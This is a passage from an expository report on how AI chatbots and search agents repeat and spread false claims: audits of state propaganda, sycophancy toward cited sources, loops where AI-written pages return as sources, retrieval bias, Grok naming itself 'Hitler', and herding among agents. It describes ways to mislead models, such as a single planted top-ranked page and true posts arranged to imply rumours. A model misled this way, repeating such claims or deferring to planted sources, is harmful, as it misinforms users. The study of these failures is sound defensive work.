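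Some topics get more coverage in a language other than English. Euronews (2025) cites a test by the newspaper Les Echos in which the chatbot from the French company Mistral repeated false information about France and its president 58% of the time in English but 31% in French. French reporters presumably cover and correct more stories about their own president.

The data-void explanation predicts these differences, but volume could also explain them. A government that controls the press adds favourable pages and removes unfavourable ones at the same time. NPR describes a study in Nature which found that models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. Such a comparison can't separate the effect of more propaganda from that of less criticism.

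### Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries in 2026

The 2025 audits did not compare chatbots with ordinary search. If a search engine also returns only false pages, a chatbot may be no worse than the tool it replaces. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) added that comparison with a test that the broadcaster ran with NewsGuard.

NewsGuard supplied 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread on websites and social media since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each claim, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. An example of the second kind, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", referred to a historic site that Russia had shelled. In mid-July, the researchers put all 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines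 (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex).

NPR checked whether each chatbot answer opened correctly, analysed the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed an answer that did all three as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically.

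The chatbots debunked the claims in about three quarters of their answers. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-drafted and human-edited trade article, reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the claim at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), and the search engines in 18 of 120 result pages (15%).

The gap between chatbots and search engines may come from Yandex, the one Russian search engine among the four. If Yandex accounted for 12 of the 18 search failures, the other three engines failed on 6 of 90 pages, the same rate as the chatbots. The standards for chatbots and search engines also differ. A search page passes if one relevant link is sound, even if the reader never clicks on it, while a chatbot can avoid complete failure with one good sentence in a bad answer.

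The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either chatbots or search links, although they too debunked most of the claims overall. The products varied a lot:

- **Google:** A summary appeared for all but three questions, and most of them debunked the claim.
- **Bing:** Summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions, and most failed to debunk the claim.
- **DuckDuckGo:** Its summaries fell between the other two, both in how often they appeared and in how well they did.

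Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. The second point has some merit because the test can't show how often ordinary users get false answers. But rare questions are where a data void would cause harm. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, so asking them again now wouldn't repeat the original test.

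#### What the chatbots did with propaganda pages

The chatbots succeeded even though, as NPR found, their answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search results linked to them. In some answers, the chatbots examined where a claim came from. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. It had traced many apparent reports to one source with a stake in the claim, which the agent in the kettle story failed to do.

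Other systems did worse on the same subject. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in its own testing, Copilot cited AmigoNews, an English-language site that French officials had linked to a network of fake news sites. DeepSeek cited the Russian outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. These sources may have caused the failures, but sparse coverage by reliable outlets would produce both.

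An AI answer can also credit a false claim to a reputable source. Meta AI attributed a story about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine, which had published no such thing. Meta AI warned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end of its answer.

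Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, so many copies of a false claim and a lack of reliable sources may work together. Abu-Fadel reports that, among claims with little credible coverage, models rejected 93% of those addressed by at least one certified fact-checker and 76% of those addressed by none.

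A single fact-check might therefore make a considerable difference. However, fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to disprove or that other people have already questioned. Even without a fact-check, the models rejected 76% of the claims, so a shortage of accurate pages makes an error more likely but not inevitable.

#### Full Fact's less favourable results

The British charity Full Fact (2026) published much less encouraging results in the same week. It asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini about material that its staff were fact-checking, and listed 39 major errors, most of them about images and videos. Several of the models treated an AI-generated picture of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as real. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as Tel Aviv.

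Full Fact also repeated its questions after publishing its articles. Some models still gave wrong answers, which suggests that a missing rebuttal was not the whole problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still classified the Artemis picture as real, and Grok did the same with a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Gemini 3.1 Pro still made the opposite mistake, misclassifying genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

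These errors don't contradict NPR's results, because the tests measured different things:

| Test | Material | Systems | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, 5 of them from NewsGuard | 4 chatbots | Supporting the claim | 5% |
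| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions about 15 state-backed claims | 6 chatbots with web access | Not challenging the claim at all | 7% |
| Full Fact, August 2026 | Fact-checked claims, mostly images and videos | 5 models, reached through an API | Major factual errors | 39 errors |

NPR asked about events that a written report can confirm or refute. To judge a picture, a model has to recognise it or match it to an article that describes it, and a rebuttal can't help if the model doesn't connect it to the picture. Full Fact also used an API, the interface for software developers, so the answers it got may differ from those in the ordinary apps. Some of the models it tested were older, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had produced most of the false answers in the Harvard study.

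Differences in scoring explain some of the apparent disagreement elsewhere. NewsGuard's usual failure rate also counts refusals to answer, which leave the user uninformed but don't spread the false claim. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (2026), Lin and Blachez report that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of pro-China claims, compared with 24% for Western chatbots, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer.

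By the stricter measure of how often they debunk a claim, chatbots went from 48% in NewsGuard's March 2025 audit to about 75% in NPR's test. The two tests used different claims, questions and systems, so better models alone can't explain the rise. Even so, the rise makes the one-in-three figure from 2025 a poor description of chatbots in 2026.

### What makes one page persuasive

In these audits, nobody controlled what the chatbots read. Two experiments did, and they help explain why a single false page can be enough.

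In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added a statement endorsing a wrong answer, which another model had picked as the most plausible mistake. They varied only the statement's source, which could be the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources that agreed, or a lookup tool that the model itself had called.

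Credible outside sources changed the models' answers far more often than users did, and the lookup tool's official output was especially influential. When the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy, which is sensible if the record is true.

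To test whether the channel mattered, Shapira and colleagues had the user report the tool's result instead of having the tool return it directly. This influenced most of the models nearly as much. The models apparently responded to the idea that somebody had looked the answer up, and only a little to how it reached them.

Agents usually receive web pages through a search tool. If they give a retrieved page some of the trust that these models gave a lookup result, a blog post may gain authority simply because the agent found it by searching. This is an inference, since the experiment's tool returned a short answer to a quiz question, not a web page with an author and an address. The tool's answer also competed only with the model's own knowledge, much like a page in a data void.

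Making models harder to persuade would also make them reject more correct information. In another comparison, half of the suggested answers were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a trustworthy source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were only 21% and 27%. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but it also rejected many good corrections. Instructing models to resist users also made them less likely to follow reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only users.

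To test the effect of search ranking, Shah and Ozgur built a synthetic web of invented articles and put a single false page first in the search results. The agents' accuracy fell sharply, even though they had unlimited access to truthful pages. They seldom searched further to check the claims in the top result.

The false page had no rival among the pages the agents read. It had no copies, so volume can't have persuaded the agents, and truthful pages existed, so there was no data void. But an accurate page far down the results doesn't help an agent that stops at the first result. A thousand copies of a false page would matter mainly if they pushed the accurate page too far down for agents to read.

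## When AI-written text returns as a source

An agent that answers from one false page misleads one user. If someone publishes that answer, the next agent can find two pages making the same claim, and the newer one seems to confirm the older. No model has to be retrained for this to happen, so the claim can return as a source within a day. Whether it gets stronger when it returns depends on how AI writers respond to the mixture of pages they read.

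### When a claim reinforces itself

Imagine an urn of coloured balls to which someone keeps adding new balls, choosing each colour according to the colours already inside. In the version used here, which is only an illustration with invented numbers, the balls are web pages about one topic, and x is the share of pages that assert a particular claim. The chance that a new AI-written page asserts the claim is:

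xᵃ / (xᵃ + (1 − x)ᵃ)

The exponent a measures how strongly AI writers favour the more common version. When a is 1, a new page asserts the claim with probability x, as it would if each writer opened one page at random and repeated it. The claim's share then stays the same on average, although chance can move it either way, especially when there are few pages. If the urn starts with one page for the claim and one against it, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 for and 40 against, the final share is usually between 50% and 70%.

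When a is greater than 1, writers exaggerate the majority, so a claim that is already ahead has a larger share of the new pages than of the old ones. This is self-reinforcement in the strict sense. A claim on more than half of the pages spreads until it is on nearly all of them, and a claim on fewer than half dwindles. For example, a writer that reads three random pages and sides with the majority behaves roughly as if a were 1.5.

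When a is less than 1, writers over-represent the less common version, and the claim's share of pages drifts towards 50%. This doesn't protect against error, because a false claim that starts on 5% of the pages would become more common.

Suppose that 60 of 100 pages assert the claim and a is 2. The chance that a new AI page asserts it is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69.2%. If AI writers add 25 pages, about 17.3 of them will assert the claim, which raises its share to 77.3 out of 125, or about 61.8%. Another 25 pages would raise it to 63.6%. With a at 1, the share would stay at 60%, and with a at 0.5, the first 25 pages would lower it to 59%. The share grows more slowly as pages accumulate, because each batch is a smaller part of the total.

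If every existing page in a data void asserts the claim, x is 1, and every new AI-written page will assert it too, whatever the value of a.

People also publish pages based on information they gathered themselves. Suppose some of the new pages come from people who tested the kettle's seal or asked the manufacturer, and one in five of them wrongly confirms the claim. The table shows where a false claim that starts at 60% ends up if a is 2.

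| Share of new pages that are independent | Final share of pages with the false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 40% | 9% |

The turning point is at about 19%. Below that, AI pages add to the false majority faster than independent pages reduce it. Above it, the correct version eventually becomes the majority, and AI writers then exaggerate that majority instead. This is why the false claim can end up on only 4% of all pages even though 20% of independent pages contain it.

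### Cautious articles that carry an error onward

The urn model assumes that a page either asserts a claim or doesn't, but real articles often mention a claim without taking a position on it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) tested what happens when such articles are used as input for later ones.

Liu used twelve facts, most of them from datasets for testing fact-checking, and changed one detail in each to make a false version. For example, one false version moved a NASA briefing about Mars from Washington to Houston. Each community had two writers run by the same model, which was Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or GLM-5.3-Flash. In every round, both writers received a packet of short texts and wrote an article of about 200 words for a general audience. The instructions did not ask them to check anything.

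After two shared rounds, Liu split each community into two branches. Both kept receiving six texts with the false version and two with the correct one. In one branch, each writer also received the two articles from the previous round. In the other, outside texts of the same length took their place, three quarters of them with the false version. By the fifth and last round, each branch had 96 new articles:

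| Final articles that… | With outside texts | With returned articles | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 (2.08 to 13.54) |
| contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 (−4.17 to 11.46) |
| endorse it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 (−22.92 to 6.25) |
| adopt the correct version | 25 | 22 | −3.12 (−9.38 to 3.12) |

When the articles returned as sources, more of the new articles contained the false claim and fewer endorsed it. Only the increase in complete false claims is statistically clear, since the interval for the change in endorsement includes zero. A supplementary run with four of the facts also showed a fall in endorsement, from 7 of 16 articles to 3.

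Both changes came mainly from Kimi-K2.6, which accounts for six of the seven additional false claims and six of the eight lost endorsements. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, endorsements rose from three to six. The effect also varied between facts. When AI-written articles returned as sources, all eight final articles about the NASA briefing gave Houston as a possible location, compared with six out of eight otherwise, but a false quotation from a German minister became less common.

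The experiment also left little room for the claim to spread, because the writers received so much false material that 89% of the articles contained the claim even without recirculation. The result is best read as a comparison between two poor sets of sources.

Even a small effect of this kind would matter, because a cautious article can contain everything a later writer needs to state a rumour as fact. An agent might write, "Some websites report that the manufacturer withdrew the K2 because its seal leaches lead, while others dispute this." The agent hasn't endorsed the rumour, but its sentence includes the product, the supposed recall and the reason for it. A later writer only has to drop "Some websites report that" and "while others dispute this" to turn it into a factual claim. "Reports differ on whether the K2 is safe" would be just as cautious without repeating the rumour.

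Liu's writers mostly kept the cautious wording, so the experiment doesn't show a cautious report turning back into a confident one. That would require a writer that drops attributions, as the tools in Hagar and colleagues' newsroom test did. The danger is therefore greatest when a claim passes through different systems, and one repeats it with its attribution before another drops the attribution.

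#### Removing the false detail

If the returned articles cause an error to persist, removing the false detail from them should help. Liu tested this on second-round articles that mentioned the false version without endorsing or rejecting it. In the NASA articles, Liu changed "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location" and left the rest of the text alone. GLM and DeepSeek then each wrote new articles from the original and the edited versions.

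The edit made almost no difference. Across the twelve facts, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it when the detail stayed in, and 36 did when it was removed. In a repeat, the count was 36 in both conditions. One article GLM wrote after the edit contained the sentence opening that Liu had changed, "Most community posts place the event in Houston".

The writers could get the detail elsewhere, because the outside texts still contained it. Many of the supposedly edited articles were also unchanged, because only 28 of 60 had an edit that passed the checks. That count includes articles on three extra facts that Liu had used to develop the method. The null result is therefore weak evidence about a closed loop in which AI articles are the only source of an error, but better evidence about the ordinary web, where correcting one page leaves the others in place. The edit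 did work for GLM on one of the extra facts, a quotation. GLM repeated the error in both articles before the edit and in neither afterwards.

### Models that retrieve their own answers

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, studied a more extreme case, in which a model's own articles gradually take over its sources. Both work at Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies gain visibility in search. The agency has a commercial interest in the subject because companies that fear dropping out of AI answers are potential customers, but the raw data are public.

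Druck and Smith collected 1,019 questions without a single correct answer, such as who the best streamers are on the video site Twitch. They had a model answer each question ten times from web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries had cited for it. The model then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles. These were added to the original pages or replaced them, and the model answered another ten times. For questions that compare named things, the answers counted as "collapsed" if all ten mentioned exactly the same names. For other questions, they counted as collapsed if every sampled pair of answers said essentially the same thing.

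In the Twitch example, the first ten answers varied. Five rounds later, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. One streamer had gone from half of the answers to all of them, while Ninja, whom the model had often mentioned at first, no longer appeared. When Druck and Smith repeated the whole simulation, different streamers remained. This resembles an urn that starts with very few balls, where chance in the early draws decides the outcome.

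The researchers added the articles in three ways. These are the shares of questions whose answers had collapsed by the end, for the version of GPT-5.2 that ChatGPT used at the time:

| What happened in each round | Questions comparing named things | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles replaced every source | 88% | 91% |
| One article replaced one source | 88% | 95% |
| One article joined a pool that the model searched | 77% | 75% |

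At the start, 2% to 3% of the comparison questions had already collapsed, compared with 21% to 32% of the others, so the final figures for the others overstate the loop's effect. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed on most questions. In total, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. A control without the model's own articles showed only ordinary random variation.

After a single article replaced an original page, 22.8% of the comparison questions had already collapsed, not much less than the 28.7% after articles had replaced every page.

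Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, the agency's own version of the report, attributes this to the weight the model gave its own writing. The model cited 38.9% of its own articles, compared with 9.4% of the other AI-written pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones. Quality explains part of the gap, since the model's articles answered the question more directly. But among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38.2% of its own and 13.3% of the others. After adjustment for eight measures of quality, the model's own pages were still about 26 percentage points more likely to be cited.

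This doesn't prove that the model recognises its own style. Each article expanded an answer that the same model had just given to the same question, so its content already matched what the model was likely to write. A test with one model's articles and another model's answers could help separate the effects of style and content, but Graphite has not yet run one.

A detector classified about 40% of the original pages for the comparison questions as AI-written, yet hardly any answers had collapsed at the start. AI text in general, at least at its January 2026 level, evidently doesn't cause collapse by itself. Answers seem to collapse only when the model's sources include its own answer to the same question.

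The simulations also left out new pages from anyone else, as in the top row of the urn table. Druck and Smith acknowledge that other writing would continue in reality, and say they omitted it to avoid guessing too many quantities. The high collapse rate therefore applies to a web where independent writing about a question has stopped. It also measures lost variety rather than falsehood, because a list of the best streamers can't be false in the way the kettle story might be.

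### How AI text crowds search results

A loop can form on the open web only if search engines return AI-written pages. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies to test this. It used 200 questions from each of four sets and added five AI-written texts per question to a collection of human-written documents. With BGE, a search method that compares meanings, AI-written texts made up more than 80% of the top five results. With BM25, an older method that matches words, they made up between 20% and 58%.

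The researchers then had models answer the questions from the search results, added the answers to the collection and repeated the process. After ten rounds, human-written texts made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. If every round added five texts per question, as the first did, the collection by then held 50 texts written to answer each specific question, enough to fill every place, so the low share is less dramatic than it sounds.

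Another result is closer to self-reinforcement. The share of correct answers hardly changed over the ten rounds, but the loop made the models more consistent. By the end, fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. When the models answered a question correctly, nearly all of the top results came to contain the correct answer. When they answered wrongly, almost none did, which left few pages that could correct the mistake.

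The models in that study date from 2023. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, ran a similar test at the search company NAVER with small models from the GPT-5 family. For each of 1,000 questions, they took ten pages from Google and added up to 20 AI-written pages, each combining material from several of the originals.

| AI-written share of all pages | Share of top ten results, BM25 | Share of top ten results, language model ranking |
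|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

The answers stayed about as accurate as before, at roughly 68% with BM25 and 70% with the language model. This is partly explained by the quality of the AI pages, since a judge model rated 67% of them as correct, compared with 52% of the originals. Combining several pages had produced better ones. But an agent that reads ten AI pages may count them as ten sources when they all summarize the same few originals.

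In terms of the urn model, ranking changes which pages a writer sees. When half of all pages were AI-written, the original pages made up only 24% of the top results under the language model's ranking. There could therefore be enough independent pages overall to check a false claim, but too few in the search results.

Yu and colleagues also tested deliberately misleading pages, which a model wrote without seeing the originals and then filled with plausible errors. These did far worse. Almost none reached the top ten when the language model ranked the results. With BM25, they took 19% of the places when they made up 67% of all pages, and the answering model almost never cited them. Crude, mass-produced falsehoods may therefore be a smaller problem than a well-written summary that happens to contain a falsehood. Commercial search engines use many signals that neither study included, so the percentages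 don't apply to Google.

Some search methods seem to favour AI text over human text with the same content. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) examines this bias in dense retrievers, which are neural networks that match questions to passages by meaning. It compares human-written passages with AI versions that mean the same. The bias changes as developers train a retriever on examples of relevant passages, so it isn't a fixed property of such systems. The study also finds that the retrievers' own measure of predictability does not account for which passages they favour, contrary to a popular explanation that they favour AI text because it is more predictable.

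*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests another cause. The passages that people marked as relevant in the training data may differ from the rest in superficial ways that have little to do with any particular question. If AI-written text shares those features, the retriever learns to rank it higher. A preference that comes from training data should be easier to remove than one built into the method, though developers would have to look for it.

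### A Google update that never happened

A loop is much harder to demonstrate outside the laboratory, because nobody records which page an AI writer read. One of the best-described cases comes from search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of getting web pages to rank higher. In *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the SEO consultant Lily Ray describes asking the AI search engine Perplexity for industry news in the autumn of 2025. The answer included Google's "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update".

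The update never happened. Google had stopped naming its core updates years earlier, and colleagues would have flooded Ray with messages about a real one. Perplexity cited two posts on SEO agency blogs, and she judged that AI had written both and made the update up. The story had also spread to other sites, and in April 2026 she reported that ChatGPT and Google's AI products still described the update as real.

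Ray's "working theory" is that an AI made up the update in one article, other sites' automated systems copied it, and AI search then treated the number of citations as proof. The case establishes that AI search presented an invention as fact for months. But Ray doesn't show which article came first or whether any of the later ones drew on an AI answer rather than on another blog. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) retold her article and described it as "a precise mechanistic account", which makes the theory sound more certain than Ray did. The retelling adds no evidence for the loop, so it is a copy in the sense used here.

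Ray's own experiment casts some doubt on how much the number of citations matters. In January 2026, she published an AI-written article about another imaginary update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI summaries repeated the story, including the pizza detail, although no other site carried it. ChatGPT repeated it too, but pointed out that it didn't match Google's official announcements. A single page had also been enough for Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking. Copies may do more to keep a claim available than to get it accepted initially.

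The experiment also shows that a test can easily start its own loop. Automated sites and news feeds picked up the article, people wrote to Ray about it, and she deleted it to stop it from spreading.

The paid version of ChatGPT behaved differently from Perplexity. When Ray asked it about a real update in March 2026, it searched in several steps and restricted some searches to the websites of specialists it named. That approach avoids most anonymous AI-written blogs, though it works only on subjects with known specialists. In May 2026, according to PPC Land, Google extended its spam policies to cover its AI answers.

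### Grok's surname

The path from one AI text to the next is a guess in the Google case, but Elon Musk's company xAI described the path for its chatbot, Grok.

The story began with an unrelated fault. According to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on 7 July 2025 accidentally brought back old instructions for Grok's account on the social network X. The update was live for 16 hours. The resulting antisemitic posts led to headlines such as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and the name became a joke across the internet.

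Less than a week later, users asked Grok 4 Heavy for its surname and it answered "Hitler", as Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) reports. In a 15 July statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, xAI explained that Grok has no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about it calling itself "MechaHitler".

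Grok's output had thus become public text and then a source for Grok. People carried out most of the steps in between by writing the jokes and news stories that the search found. The question was also a nearly perfect data void, because no page could give Grok's real surname. No outside source has confirmed xAI's account, but it fits the timing and the answer.

The loop also changed the text's meaning. The news stories accurately reported that Grok had called itself by that name, but Grok then dropped the attribution and stated part of the name as a fact about itself.

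xAI responded by adding a line to Grok's instructions. It told the chatbot to base its answers on independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The mention of Musk addressed a related habit. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok had reacted to questions about its opinions by looking up what Musk had said. An instruction like this can help when a page names Grok as the speaker. It is no help with an unsigned article about kettles that Grok, or any other model, wrote last month.

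### An agent that searches for its first guess

In the smallest loop, an agent's guess shapes its search, and the results then support the guess. This happens within one search session and leaves nothing on the web. Suppose the K2's owner asks whether the kettle is safe, and the agent guesses that there may have been a recall. It searches for "K2 kettle recall lead" and finds the five pages that use those words, but not a laboratory report titled "Materials testing of kettle seals".

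Fan and colleagues (2026), at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, looked for this habit in *LiveBrowseComp*. They traced where the key information in each search query had first appeared. In every model they analysed, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a page it had found, and the share passed 60% later in the search. When a search returned a document that supported the correct answer, the models used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time.

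A query that comes from a guess isn't necessarily a mistake. Scientists test hypotheses this way, and for a hard question about a well-known subject, guessing and then checking may be quickest. What the agent does when the check fails matters more.

The researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer and left only irrelevant or misleading ones. They then tested six models, giving each four attempts at every question. On average, the models answered 6.2% of the questions correctly at least once, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% without search to 8.0% with it.

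Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents use search mainly to confirm their existing beliefs. But an agent that always kept its first guess would have scored about as well as it did without search, and these agents often gave up correct answers when they found no support for them. This suggests that they keep their first answers less often than Fan and colleagues' interpretation implies, but are easy to mislead when a search returns only bad pages.

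The researchers then wrote 335 new questions about obscure facts from the previous 90 days, which the models could not have learned in training. Without search, all eleven models tested answered fewer than 2% correctly. With search, they scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on an older test. People found the two tests about equally hard, solving 31% and 30% of the questions. Models evidently search less well when they have no good guess to start from, which is also when they depend most on what the web contains.

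*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested how often a wrong guess persists after a search, which none of the evidence above measures. It used invented questions and small collections of documents, with equal numbers of documents supporting a right and a wrong answer. In one condition, the user added a wrong suggestion and asked the agent to check it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost as a result, and how much less often its searches found any evidence for the correct answer.

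| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in finding contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | none detected | none detected |

The loop is clearest in the two GPT models. Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, and because the search tool matched words, it more often returned result pages that mostly supported the wrong answer. A search engine that matched meanings might have reduced the effect. Qwen3-Next usually found the contrary documents but opened them less often, while GLM-5 and Haiku mostly opened them and still got more answers wrong.

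The wrong idea came from a user, so the losses may partly reflect deference to the user. When the agents had to state their own first guess instead, the effects were smaller and less consistent, so an agent's own guess may be less dangerous than one from someone else.

The first document an agent finds can have a similar influence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how an early supporting document can lead an agent to send similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds counterevidence. Xiao and Yu tested the effect of order by swapping the positions of a correct and an incorrect document on the first page of results. Putting the incorrect one first clearly increased wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start instead of searching for it, order had a detectable effect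 in only one of them.

Telling an agent to look for evidence against its leading answer raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for another. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points and Qwen3-Next gained 23.0. MiniMax M2.5 lost 10.5 points, even though it opened contrary evidence more often.

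## How an accepted claim spreads from one agent to others

A wrong answer can spread from one agent to others by four main routes. Agents may watch the same feed of posts and choices, exchange messages and summaries, or read from the same stored memory. Software may also combine several agents' answers into one, using a vote or a judge. Unlike public web pages, these routes need no search engine, and they can carry a claim through a whole team within minutes.

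### A shared feed

Suppose many agents decide, one after another, whether to recommend the K2. Each has private evidence that is correct 70% of the time and sees the earlier agents' recommendations, but not the evidence behind them. In 1992, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that such a group can settle on the wrong recommendation even if every member reasons well. They called this an information cascade, in which agents' choices no longer depend on their own evidence.

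The first agent follows its own evidence. If the second agent's evidence agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is balanced, and in this version the agent follows its own evidence. The first two choices therefore reveal what both agents knew. If they match, the third agent has two pieces of evidence for that choice and at most one against it, so it copies them whatever it has found. The fourth agent learns nothing new from the third's choice, so it copies too, and so does every agent after it. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

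The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they disagree, and the process restarts. The share of cascades that are wrong is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. After ten agents a cascade has almost certainly begun, and another thousand agents won't change the outcome. If 101 agents voted using only their own evidence, the majority would be wrong less than once in 50,000 times.

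The share of cascades that are wrong depends on how agents break ties. In the version of the model described in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of this research, an agent with balanced evidence tosses a coin. Its choice then reveals less about its evidence, and the share of wrong cascades rises to 24.7%.

Cascades are also fragile. A thousand agents who copied the first two add nothing to the first two agents' evidence, so a careful observer should be only 84.5% sure that the crowd is right. *A Bayesian model of information cascades* (2021) notes that new public information can break a cascade. In this example, a single published test that contradicted the crowd would make agents use their own evidence again, even if the test were no more reliable than that evidence.

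*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents following a similar procedure start to herd after a finite number of steps. Real models don't follow that procedure exactly, so experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is.

#### Visible popularity

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, an experiment on people, for 13 language models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups of 720 agents, each agent also saw how many recommendations every song already had, while agents in a comparison group did not.

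Seeing the counts changed which songs each model favoured. The recommendations moved away from the comparison group's about nine times as far as in the human experiment when the songs were in random order, and about four times as far when popular songs came first. For all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the comparison group did.

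The comparison with humans is rough, because people listened to real music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics. There is also no correct opinion of a song, so following the crowd does less harm than it would with a claim about lead in a kettle.

Stronger models herded less. With popular songs first, GPT-5 came close to the human result, while the small Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports the opposite trend. Its small models agreed with each other about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. But strong models may agree because each would have reached the same answer alone. Hashemi and colleagues could separate copying from this kind of agreement because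 they had a group without counts, so their result is more convincing on this point.

The number of accounts that share a post, as well as the proportion, can affect whether an agent shares it too. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. They almost never shared it when 2 out of 10 had, but did so far more often when 20 out of 100 had. An agent that follows many accounts may therefore be easier to sway than one that follows few, even if the same proportion of those accounts are fake.

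#### True posts and a false connection

A feed can mislead agents even if every post in it is true. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) used 1,090 rumours from six news events, including the 2014 Sydney café siege. For each rumour, a team of GPT-4.1-mini agents selected true material and arranged it into posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact. Other agents read the posts and wrote down their own conclusions before judging whether the feed supported the rumour.

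In one Sydney feed, a count of 13 people appeared next to reports about hostages. An agent concluded that there were 13 hostages, although no post contained that claim. Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65% of the rumours.

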